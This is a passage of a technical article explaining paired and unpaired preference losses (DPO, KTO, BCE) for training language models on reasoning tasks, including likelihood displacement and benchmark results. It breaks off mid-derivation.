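# Paired and unpaired preference data for training language models to reason

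## Paired comparisons, unpaired labels and reasoning tasks

Preference data show how people, models or programs judged text written by a language model. A paired record contains two responses to the same problem and marks the better one. An unpaired record contains one response labeled good or bad, and the dataset need not include another response to that problem. Developers train models on both kinds of data after the initial training on large bodies of text. The practice developed around chat assistants, and researchers now also apply it to multi-step reasoning problems, especially in mathematics and programming.

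People easily confuse two questions: whether the data must contain pairs, and whether the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, should compare the two members of a pair or score each by itself. A team can collect pairs and then train with a loss that ignores the pairing.

### The model and the copy it starts from

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to a problem. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it and repeats until it draws the token that ends the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. This product is small even when each token is likely. For example, thirty tokens at 90 per cent each give about 4 per cent. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this section, "response" means everything the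 model writes for a problem, including its reasoning, and "final answer" means only the result it reaches.

A model asked to compute 17 × 24 might split it into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Another response might make the same split but miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58 and get 398. The model gives some probability to both responses and to many others, including other ways of reaching 408. Since these probabilities sum to one, training that lowers the probability of the 398 response must raise the probability of other responses, which aren't necessarily correct.

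Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation learning, is the simplest way to change the log-probability a model gives a response. SFT raises the log-probability of good responses, token by token, and uses no bad ones, so it would train on the 408 response and discard the 398 response. Preference optimisation is the general name for training that uses judgements of better and worse, including bad responses. It usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and it keeps a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, to measure change against.

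Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual aim of such training as a trade-off. Training should maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the reward is a number that says how good a response is. The KL divergence takes the responses that the trained model writes and averages the log of their probability under the trained model divided by their probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. β is the price of drifting, or the strength of the tie to the reference model.

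The solution that Rafailov and colleagues give for this trade-off shows how much β matters. At the optimum, the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by e raised to (the difference in reward ÷ β). Suppose the reference model writes the 408 response and the 398 response equally often, and the correct one has a reward one unit higher. The trained model should favour the correct response by 2.7 to 1 with β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. Training ties the model to the reference because a learned reward is accurate only for responses like those on which developers fitted it, and because a model without this tie can end up repeating the same few high-scoring responses.

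### One slip, recorded in two ways

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the training library TRL, lays out both kinds of record. Filled in with the multiplication, they look like this:

| Kind of data | Problem | Response | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, a single record | 17 × 24 | 340 + 68 = 408 | chosen |
| | | 340 + 58 = 398 | rejected |
| Unpaired, one record | 17 × 24 | 340 + 68 = 408 | good |
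| Unpaired, another record | 17 × 24 | 340 + 58 = 398 | bad |

In this case, a paired comparison and two unpaired labelled examples carry the same information, because anyone with both examples can match them by problem and rebuild the pair. If either example is missing, the pair can't be rebuilt, but the other is still usable on its own.

Converting pairs to labels can also lose or distort information. A pair ranks two responses without showing whether either is good, and Hugging Face warns that the chosen and rejected responses may both be good or both be bad. For example, if both responses reach the correct answer, 408, and a reader preferred the shorter one, it would be false to label the rejected response "bad".

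### Where the judgements come from

In chat, the standard judgement is a ranking, in which a person picks the better of two answers the model wrote to the same prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, explain why, using summaries as an example: there is no clear sense in which a summary is "correct", but one of any two will typically be better.

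A language model can also do the judging. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model rate reasoning from 1 to 5 on several criteria, such as whether each step follows from the one before. Such scores can produce paired data, by marking the higher-scoring response as chosen, or unpaired data, by using a threshold to label each response.

Unpaired data commonly comes from users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such feedback as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. This is plausible, since the user has only one response to look at, but the paper makes the claim to motivate its method, and its experiments compare models rather than collection costs.

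For mathematics and code, labels can also come from a verifier, which is a program or reference solution used to mark a final answer or a piece of code as right or wrong. To check an answer to 17 × 24, it needs only the number 408. For code, the verifier can be a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its output. Developers sometimes mix methods. The public dataset from which Lee and colleagues built their pairs holds two to four responses per problem from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A checking program marked most of these responses, and a language model judged the rest.

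A verifier makes "good" an absolute label, one that doesn't depend on the reader or on the other responses. The 398 response is wrong even if the next attempt is much worse. Labels for conversation are rarely absolute. A thumbs up looks absolute in the data file, but it records that a reply met one user's standard on one day, and another user's standard may differ.

However, the label covers only what the verifier checks. A response that computes 17 × 24 using 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58 makes two errors that cancel, so it passes with the correct answer, 408. Code has a similar gap. Askell and colleagues point out that code either passes its tests or doesn't, while its quality looks more like a continuum. Two correct responses can therefore differ in quality, and a paired comparison can record that difference when the verifier's labels cannot.

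### Pairs in the data and pairs in the loss

A paired loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard one. An unpaired loss scores each response by itself, and the best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Crossing the two kinds of data with the two kinds of loss gives four cells:

| | Paired loss | Unpaired loss |
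|---|---|---|
| **Paired data** | Direct use: 408 against 398 | Split the pair: 408 as good, 398 as bad |
| **Unpaired data** | Empty until someone samples and judges a counterpart | Direct use: 398 as bad, with or without a 408 |

Paired data is routinely split into unpaired examples. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the software does this automatically, labelling every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad, so that n pairs become 2n examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in their experiments and called it a "naive assumption". Splitting is harmless when a verifier has marked one response right and the other wrong. It can mislabel responses that were only ranked against each other, and Hugging Face recommends checking absolute ratings before the split.

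Converting an unpaired example into a pair requires producing the missing response, so Hugging Face's table of conversions includes a route from paired to unpaired data but none in the other direction. With a verifier, this takes only computation, because the model can attempt a problem such as 17 × 24 repeatedly until it gets it wrong. A model that succeeds 95 times in 100 needs twenty attempts on average to produce an error, and one that never errs on the problem never supplies a rejected response. Lee and colleagues dealt with this limit by keeping only problems that already had at least one right and one wrong response, then drawing 16,500 of them at random. In conversation, the new reply also needs a new judgement from a person or a model, which is the expensive part.

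The table also helps in interpreting experiments. Running DPO and KTO on the same pairs compares the losses on fixed data, while running KTO with and without the counterparts shows the effect of changing only the data. If a study runs DPO on pairs and KTO on a separate collection of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, both the loss and the data change, so the cause of any difference in results is unclear.

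### Four benchmarks

Four test sets are common in this literature. GSM8K, introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), holds 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations each, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), holds 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five difficulty levels, with final answers that a program can check by exact match. Some of those problems came from AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), and researchers use recent AIME exams as separate, harder tests. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) tests coding and keeps adding new problems, which lowers the chance that a model was trained on them.

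Some of these scores are more reliable than others. Lee and colleagues put GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, in their easy group and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams in their hard group. The AIME sets are so small that a single run is noisy, and a two-point gain on one run means little. The team averaged sixteen attempts per problem.

### An early comparison of rankings and pass/fail labels

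The contrast between relative and absolute judgements is older than DPO and KTO. In 2021 Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, asked when learning from good and bad examples beats imitating the good ones. They took models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters and trained them to give each response a score, with the loss

log(1 + e^(score of the bad response − score of the good response))

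which shrinks as the good response pulls ahead. For comparison they trained other models to imitate the good member of each pair, and read off which responses those models found more probable.

Scoring models clearly outperformed imitation models on ranked data, and their lead often grew with model size. One ranked task had 64,000 training pairs of article summaries that human workers had compared. On binary data, where a response either passes or fails, the two kinds of model mostly performed about equally. The binary task closest to reasoning used about 500,000 Python functions with unit tests. Models wrote eight attempts at each function, and the researchers paired attempts that passed with attempts that failed. Both kinds of trained model then picked the best of up to 100 new attempts, and the scoring models found working code about as often as the imitation models did.

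The experiment can't show that pairs help and labels don't, because the binary data were also pairs and went through the same paired loss. The two kinds of data differed in whether the judgement placed a response on a scale or marked it as a pass or fail. The trained models also only scored responses and did not write them. Askell and colleagues expected a better judge to improve later reinforcement learning, but these runs did not test that. The models trained by imitation also had an advantage in code, since the underlying models had already been trained on a great deal of Python.

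In the same work, however, separate judgements worked better than comparisons in a preparatory round before the main training, which used public data such as Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. Some models learned which of two posts ranked higher, while others learned to call the better post in each pair good and the worse one bad. The models trained on separate judgements did better on new tasks, by about 5 points of accuracy after further training on only 500 pairs of new data and by about 2 points after 5,000. The researchers' explanation was that a model that has learned one ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another, and a test on synthetic data appeared to confirm this.

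A result in mathematics already conflicted with this finding. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, then used it to pick the best of many candidates. Performance improved faster with more data than it did with fine-tuning, so binary judgements beat imitation in this case. Askell and colleagues suspected that the results differed because imitation had much less data in mathematics, a few thousand problems compared with millions of Python files, and was therefore much easier to beat.

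## How a loss that compares two responses trains a model

Before DPO, teams usually learned from comparisons in two stages. They first trained a reward model, a separate network, to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed with DPO that a team can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs with one loss. A single cancellation in the derivation gives the paired loss both its main advantage and its main weakness.

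### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the trade-off in the previous section: maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward r, the model that does best at this trade-off gives response y to problem x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The products no longer sum to one, so the formula divides them by their total, Z(x), which is called the partition function:

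Z(x) = the sum, over all possible responses y, of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y) ÷ β)

The 408 and 398 responses have rewards of 1 and 0. If the reference model writes only these two, each half the time, and β = 1, then Z is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.86, and the new probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. A real model can write too many different responses to sum over them all, and even a good estimate of Z takes a lot of computation.

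Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term, the implicit reward, measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. The second, the partition term, depends on the problem but not on the response. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 and the partition term is 0.62, so adding the terms gives the rewards of 1 and 0.

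The last ingredient is an assumption about how judges choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, a judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). The function σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters here. The partition term is in both rewards, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin, with y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one:

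margin = β log(π(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x))

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

This is the loss that Askell and colleagues used in 2021 to train scoring models, with the implicit reward in place of the score. The language model therefore both generates and scores responses, without a separate reward model.

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × (gradient of log π(y_w|x) − gradient of log π(y_l|x))

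The gradient of a log-probability is the change in parameters that raises it fastest, so the step combines a change that raises the chosen response's log-probability with an equally weighted change that lowers the rejected one's. The weight σ(−margin) starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair badly wrong, and approaches 0 once the model ranks it clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

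### What the subtraction removes

Comparing two responses to the same problem cancels the partition term Z and any other part of the reward that depends only on the problem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such an amount lead to the same preferences and the same best model. If a strict grader takes three points off every response to a hard problem, someone who reads the scores one at a time can't tell whether a low score reflects a poor response or a hard problem. Comparing two responses to the same problem avoids this confusion because both lost the same three points. An unpaired loss has no second response to subtract, so it needs a substitute for Z.

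A drawback of this loss is that it does not measure how likely the chosen response is in absolute terms. If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, the margin and the loss do not change. The table shows two possible outcomes of training on one pair with β = 0.1. The log-ratio is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

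| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen response | 0 | −5 | +2 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | 0 | −30 | −23 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Chosen response compared with before | – | about 150 times less likely | about 7 times more likely |

A developer can't distinguish the outcomes from the loss alone. Outcome A may be less harmful than the figure of 150 suggests, because that figure applies to one exact text. If the response is 500 tokens long, a fall of 5 in its log-probability is an average drop of about 1 per cent in each token's probability. The damage depends on where the lost probability went, since the model might now prefer a different correct solution or a wrong one.

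### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this behaviour likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each response was a single token. When they trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They explain this result using the vectors that a model stores for each token. The update follows the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".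 This subtraction largely cancels whatever the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one DPO step does to responses of any length. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability, and C for a positive number that includes the step size. Then, approximately,

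change in log π(y_w|x) = C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l|x) = C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The product g_w·g_l, or overlap, measures how much a change that raises one response also raises the other. Suppose the squared lengths ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² are 4 and 9. With an overlap of 3, the chosen response gains 1 unit and the rejected one loses 6, as intended. With an overlap of 5, the chosen response loses 1 unit and the rejected one loses 4. The margin still grows, so the loss still falls. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. They often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, in which case both probabilities can fall. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both can rise, making the model more likely to write the rejected response.

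The paper's analysis of simplified models also shows that the overlap grows as the two responses share more tokens. This is a concern for mathematics and code, where a right and a wrong response may be identical except for one mistake.

### Pairs that are almost copies

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, ran DPO on pairs of this kind. Their task was tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request that names a program and gives the values it needs. They had a language model insert an error from a checklist, such as a missing or redundant value, into correct requests. In one example, the task is to find the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. Both responses call the right two programs with the right values, and the rejected one differs only by a stray "n": 4 in the area calculation.

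Cui and colleagues plotted the gradient during DPO training and found that it shrank towards zero, since each step subtracts two nearly equal gradients. The log-probabilities of the correct requests also fell along with those of the incorrect ones, which is direct evidence of displacement. The team then switched to the unpaired loss KTO, and Llama 3.1 8B's average score for naming the right program and values, over five test sets, rose from 64.7 before this training to 73.4 after it. They give no tool-calling score for the DPO model, so the effect of displacement on accuracy is unknown, and the gain can't be credited to the change of loss.

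Shared wording does not reliably predict displacement in every dataset. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues linked displacement to a small edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a set of chat comparisons, by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity. Edit distance did not predict in which groups the chosen responses would become less likely, but a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors for the two responses did. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the most similar groups and became more likely in the least similar ones. The two findings may be compatible, because pairs that differ by a single token are typical of the tool-calling data but probably rare in chat data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September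 2026) still treated displacement as a problem related to pairs that are similar by the model's own measures.

Razin and colleagues found the most serious damage in safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, and the share of requests it refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the pairs for the models they tested, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal while it was meant to raise the probability of another. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose two responses were least similar prevented the drop.

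The experiments did not cover mathematics, and it isn't obvious how this carries over. Like a refusal and a harmful answer, a right and a wrong solution differ in the property being judged, which for a verifier is correctness, but the two solutions can still share most of their text.

### Why verified answers add to the pressure

Human judges disagree, so the average loss is lowest at a finite margin. If 73 per cent of them prefer one response, that margin is 1, and a larger one raises the loss. A verifier always labels the correct response as the preferred one, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that, in theory, this drives the probability of the wrong response to zero even with a large β, which is meant to keep the model close to the reference model. The paper argues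 that lowering the probability of wrong solutions this far can make the whole model worse, because they share many tokens with correct ones.

The chosen response's probability has little room to rise. Suppose the reference model wrote both responses in the pair and solves the problem half the time. Even if training moved all the probability from wrong responses to right ones, the right ones would on average only double in probability, which adds 0.69 to their log-ratio. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.5 requires a gap of 25 between the two log-ratios, so more than 24 of it must come from lowering the rejected response's log-ratio. If the model already solves the problem 95 per cent of the time, the chosen response's log-ratio can rise by only 0.05 on average. A model can exceed this limit by memorising particular training responses, but that is unlikely to help it with new problems.

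Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a related flaw in the derivation. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a much weaker objective, which penalizes departures from the reference model only on responses in the training data. The best model under that objective gives the chosen and rejected responses each at most 37 per cent (1/e) of its original probability, as long as some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet when the data contain two responses to a problem and the model can write many others.

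*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" that arises when training lowers the probability of a response. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO moves probability from almost every response to the one that was already most likely. On a reasoning problem, this would do little harm if that response is correct, but a lot if it is a common mistake.

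### Putting a floor under the chosen response

Early fixes from 2024 restore some control over the absolute probability. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which leaves DPO unchanged while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. If it becomes less likely, a penalty reduces the margin by β × λ × the fall in log-probability, where λ sets the strength. In outcome A, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 5. With λ = 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which cancels the whole margin, so the loss returns to 0.693 and outcome A no longer reduces it.

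*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive doesn't remove the imbalance. Its ideal solution still gives the rejected response zero probability, but requires only that the chosen response's probability be above zero. In the paper's experiments, rejected responses continued to dominate training, which can make the model more likely to write text unlike anything in the data.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added a plain imitation term to the loss:

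loss = DPO loss − α × log π(y_w|x) ÷ (length of the chosen response)

The extra term depends only on the chosen response and falls whenever that response becomes more likely, so the combined loss is no longer purely paired. For GSM8K, the researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the correct final answer with solutions that didn't, and trained on about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They did much the same with MATH and with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives percentage accuracy after one round.

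| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

The combined loss did best on all three. Running SFT first and DPO afterwards did not work as well, because DPO then undid the benefit on both sets of mathematics problems. The researchers also repeated the procedure, with each new model writing the next set of pairs, and reached 81.6 per cent on GSM8K after four rounds and 20.8 per cent on MATH after three.

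It is less clear how much of this is due to displacement. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, but accuracy rose by six points. On MATH, that log-probability rose slightly and accuracy did not improve. A falling likelihood is therefore a warning sign but a poor measure of reasoning ability. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the harm to reasoning only as something researchers believe. Imitation alone also accounts for most of the gain on MATH, where the comparison added about one point, while on GSM8K it added eight. Pang and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were needed on GSM8K because imitation alone had made them more likely too.

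The balance between the two terms depends on the length of the chosen response. With the values that Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K (α = 1 and β = 0.1), the added term raises the log-probability of a 100-token response with a weight of 0.01. The DPO term's weight starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.008 once the margin reaches 2.5, so the added term gradually becomes the stronger of the two. For a response of 10,000 tokens, which a current reasoning model may well write, the same α gives the added term a weight a hundred times smaller. Pang and colleagues also say that their model wrote its own pairs, and that they did not know whether the added term would be necessary for responses from other models.

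The added term has since become routine, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a single setting in TRL. Pipano and colleagues address displacement without an extra term. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the response's current probability relative to the reference model, so β doubles when a chosen response becomes half as likely, and the loss resists a further fall more strongly. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality. They trained on summaries and tested on summaries and chat, so whether SquaredPO helps with reasoning is still unknown.

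### What later experiments found

Results since 2025 confirm that plain DPO can damage a model's mathematics, though its effect varies widely. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), DPO cut one model's GSM8K accuracy by 61 points, to 27.3 per cent, and raised another's by 0.9 points. The paper does not trace the damage to displacement. The training curves in *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) come closer to showing displacement. On reasoning data, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stopped growing late in training, while that of the rejected ones dropped sharply. *ACPO* (2026) found a more pronounced version of this pattern in models that process images as well as text, where the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined.

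A difference in length between the two responses can make the problem worse. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning declined when researchers tried to make a model more concise by training it on pairs with a shorter chosen solution. This happened with both DPO and SimPO, a paired loss that averages log-probabilities over the length of each response, and the paper attributes it to gradient entanglement. This fits an earlier observation by Razin and colleagues that the pairs their score flagged as most similar often had a longer rejected response.

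Displacement does not always occur. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes DPO on 67,822 pairs of mathematics solutions written by models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these pairs made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. The paper attributes this to the chosen solutions being ones that a model of that size could plausibly have written, unlike solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model, which the smaller model often cannot reproduce.

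## How a loss that labels single responses trains a model

A paired loss uses only the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, so it does not need to define what counts as a high or low reward. An unpaired loss has one response and a label, so it needs a reference value to compare that response's implicit reward with.

The right level is hard to find because the partition term doesn't cancel when a response isn't paired with another. If "good" means a reward above some fixed standard, the matching level of implicit reward is that standard minus β log Z(x), which changes from problem to problem and is impractical to compute. Each unpaired loss therefore uses a substitute that is easier to compute, the simplest being zero.

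### Labelling as classification

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual loss for training a program to sort things into two classes. Applied to a response with implicit reward r, it is

loss for a good response = −log σ(r)

loss for a bad response = −log σ(−r)

Training raises the log-probability of a good response with the coefficient β × σ(−r) and lowers that of a bad response with the coefficient β × σ(r).

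In outcome A of the previous section, β is 0.1 and the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses are −5 and −30, so their implicit rewards are −0.5 and −3.0. BCE pushes the chosen response up with a coefficient of 0.062. DPO's coefficient depends only on the margin of 2.5 and is 0.0076, about an eighth as large. DPO's loss is the same in outcomes A and B, while BCE's loss for the pair is 1.02 in A and 0.69 in B.

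At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and both BCE coefficients are 0.05, so if both halves of a split pair are in the same batch, the first BCE step is the same as the first DPO step. If that step makes the chosen response less likely under DPO, it does so under BCE too. The two losses diverge afterwards, because BCE gives a chosen response a larger coefficient when it loses probability.

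In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the squared gradient lengths were 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the overlap was 5, so a DPO step lowered the chosen response's log-probability. With BCE's coefficients in outcome A (0.062 up and 0.0047 down), a step instead raises it by about 0.062 × 4 − 0.0047 × 5 = 0.2 units. But the same step also raises the rejected response's log-probability, by about 0.062 × 5 − 0.0047 × 9 = 0.3 units.

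*Surgical Post-Training* describes the extreme case, in which training on right responses alone also makes similar wrong ones more likely. It calls this the "pull-up" effect. Suppose a right and a wrong response share their first twenty lines. Making the right response more likely makes those lines more likely, and so the wrong response too. When the loss also pushes down the wrong response, the shared lines contribute to the gradient twice, with opposite signs. The two contributions cancel exactly in DPO, but under BCE they cancel only while the two responses' coefficients are equal.

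BCE also differs from SFT, which always uses a coefficient of 1, even for a response that the model already produces almost every time. Under BCE, the coefficient for a good response falls to 0.012 at an implicit reward of 2 and keeps shrinking as the reward rises. *Surgical Post-Training* compares this to early stopping on each example, and credits the shrinking coefficient with keeping the model close to the reference model.

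### KTO and its reference point

KTO takes its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory people measure an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, each further gain matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. A value function expresses this as a curve. Kahneman and Tversky's curve raised gains and losses to the power 0.88 and made losses count 2.25 times as much. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with σ, because the exponent made training numerically unstable:

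value of a good response = λ_D × σ(β × (log-ratio − z0))

value of a bad response = λ_U × σ(β × (z0 − log-ratio))

loss = λ_D or λ_U, according to the label, − value

λ_D and λ_U are weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") examples, both 1 by default. The reference point is β × z0 in units of implicit reward. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on these formulas for programming, with an outcome label of 1 or 0.

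In theory, z0 is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, so a good response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above the average for the trained model's own responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this discourages blunt changes, because a change that raises both the good response's log-ratio and the KL divergence makes no progress.

An exact z0 for each problem would also remove the partition term. For the best model, β times the average log-ratio equals the average reward minus β log Z(x). Subtracting this from the implicit reward of one response cancels β log Z(x) and leaves the response's true reward minus the average reward.

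However, an exact z0 would require sampling many responses to every problem during training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it in three steps:

1. Match each problem in a small batch with the response to the next problem.
2. Average the log-ratios of these mismatched responses.
3. Replace the average with zero if it is negative, and use the result for the whole batch.

If four mismatched log-ratios are 3, −1, 2 and 4, then z0 is their mean, 2, and a good response with a log-ratio of 1.5 counts as a small loss because it falls below z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using the matched responses because people often pick those as clear examples of good or bad, and their log-ratios are unusually large. A mismatched response such as "340 + 68 = 408" makes no sense after a question about train timetables, so its log-ratio there mostly reflects whether training has made the model more inclined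 to write such text in general.

The researchers say that the estimate takes little compute but is biased. It also gives every problem in the batch the same z0, so the partition term no longer cancels. They hold z0 constant when they compute the gradient, and say that a developer can set it to zero if the reference model has already gone through SFT on the same good responses. With z0 at zero, KTO differs from BCE only in the shape of its curve.

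The shape matters a good deal. Writing u for β × (log-ratio − z0), KTO changes a response's log-probability with the coefficient

λ × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u))

This is largest at u = 0 and shrinks in both directions. The table compares it with BCE for a good response, with β = 0.1, λ = 1 and z0 = 0.

| Implicit reward of a good response | KTO coefficient | BCE coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
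| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| −0.5 | 0.024 | 0.062 |
| −3 | 0.0045 | 0.095 |
| −10 | 0.0000045 | 0.100 |

The two losses treat a well-learned response alike but differ on one that has gone badly wrong. BCE pushes it harder, up to the limit of β, while KTO practically ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO's behaviour a possible "blessing in disguise", since a response labelled good that the model fails to learn may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore hard but necessary examples, and suggest using a smaller β and more passes over the data. Their evidence favours the KTO curve on noisy data. When they trained on chat comparisons, replacing it with a log σ curve lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points. A verifier makes fewer labelling mistakes than a crowd of users, so KTO's protection against wrong labels should matter less with verifier labels.

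Whether a response is "hard" in this context depends little on the difficulty of the problem, because every log-ratio is zero at the start of training. A correct proof and a correct multiplication therefore begin with the same coefficient. KTO stops learning from a response only after training has moved the response's implicit reward far from the reference point.

Displacement can also occur with KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both fall if the learning rate, which scales each training step, is too high. But KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO. They attribute this to smaller implicit rewards, though KTO's first step is also only half the size of DPO's at the same learning rate.

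### When one label outnumbers the other

Pairs always contain as many chosen responses as rejected ones, but labels can come in any proportion. KTO corrects for this with λ_D and λ_U. With n_D good and n_U bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) ÷ (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

With one good example for every ten bad ones, this means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. A model that solves 95 per cent of its problems produces nineteen good responses for each bad one, so λ_D = 1 would go with a λ_U between about 13 and 19.

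The rule comes from trial and error. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on three sets of chat comparisons and a ratio of 1 to 1 on a fourth, UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that good examples should get slightly more weight because most benchmarks reward producing good responses more than avoiding bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest that bad examples might need more weight.

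These weights balance the totals over a whole dataset, but not within each topic. If a model is good at algebra and poor at geometry, most good responses will be about algebra and most bad ones about geometry, and no choice of the two weights can change that. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a later unpaired loss, addresses this by reweighting the bad examples according to their problems.

### BCO and the return of the comparison

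Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, began by asking why labels work at all. They prove that the BCE loss on a split pair is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pair. The proof rests on multiplying out

(1 + e^(−r_w)) × (1 + e^(r_l)) = 1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)

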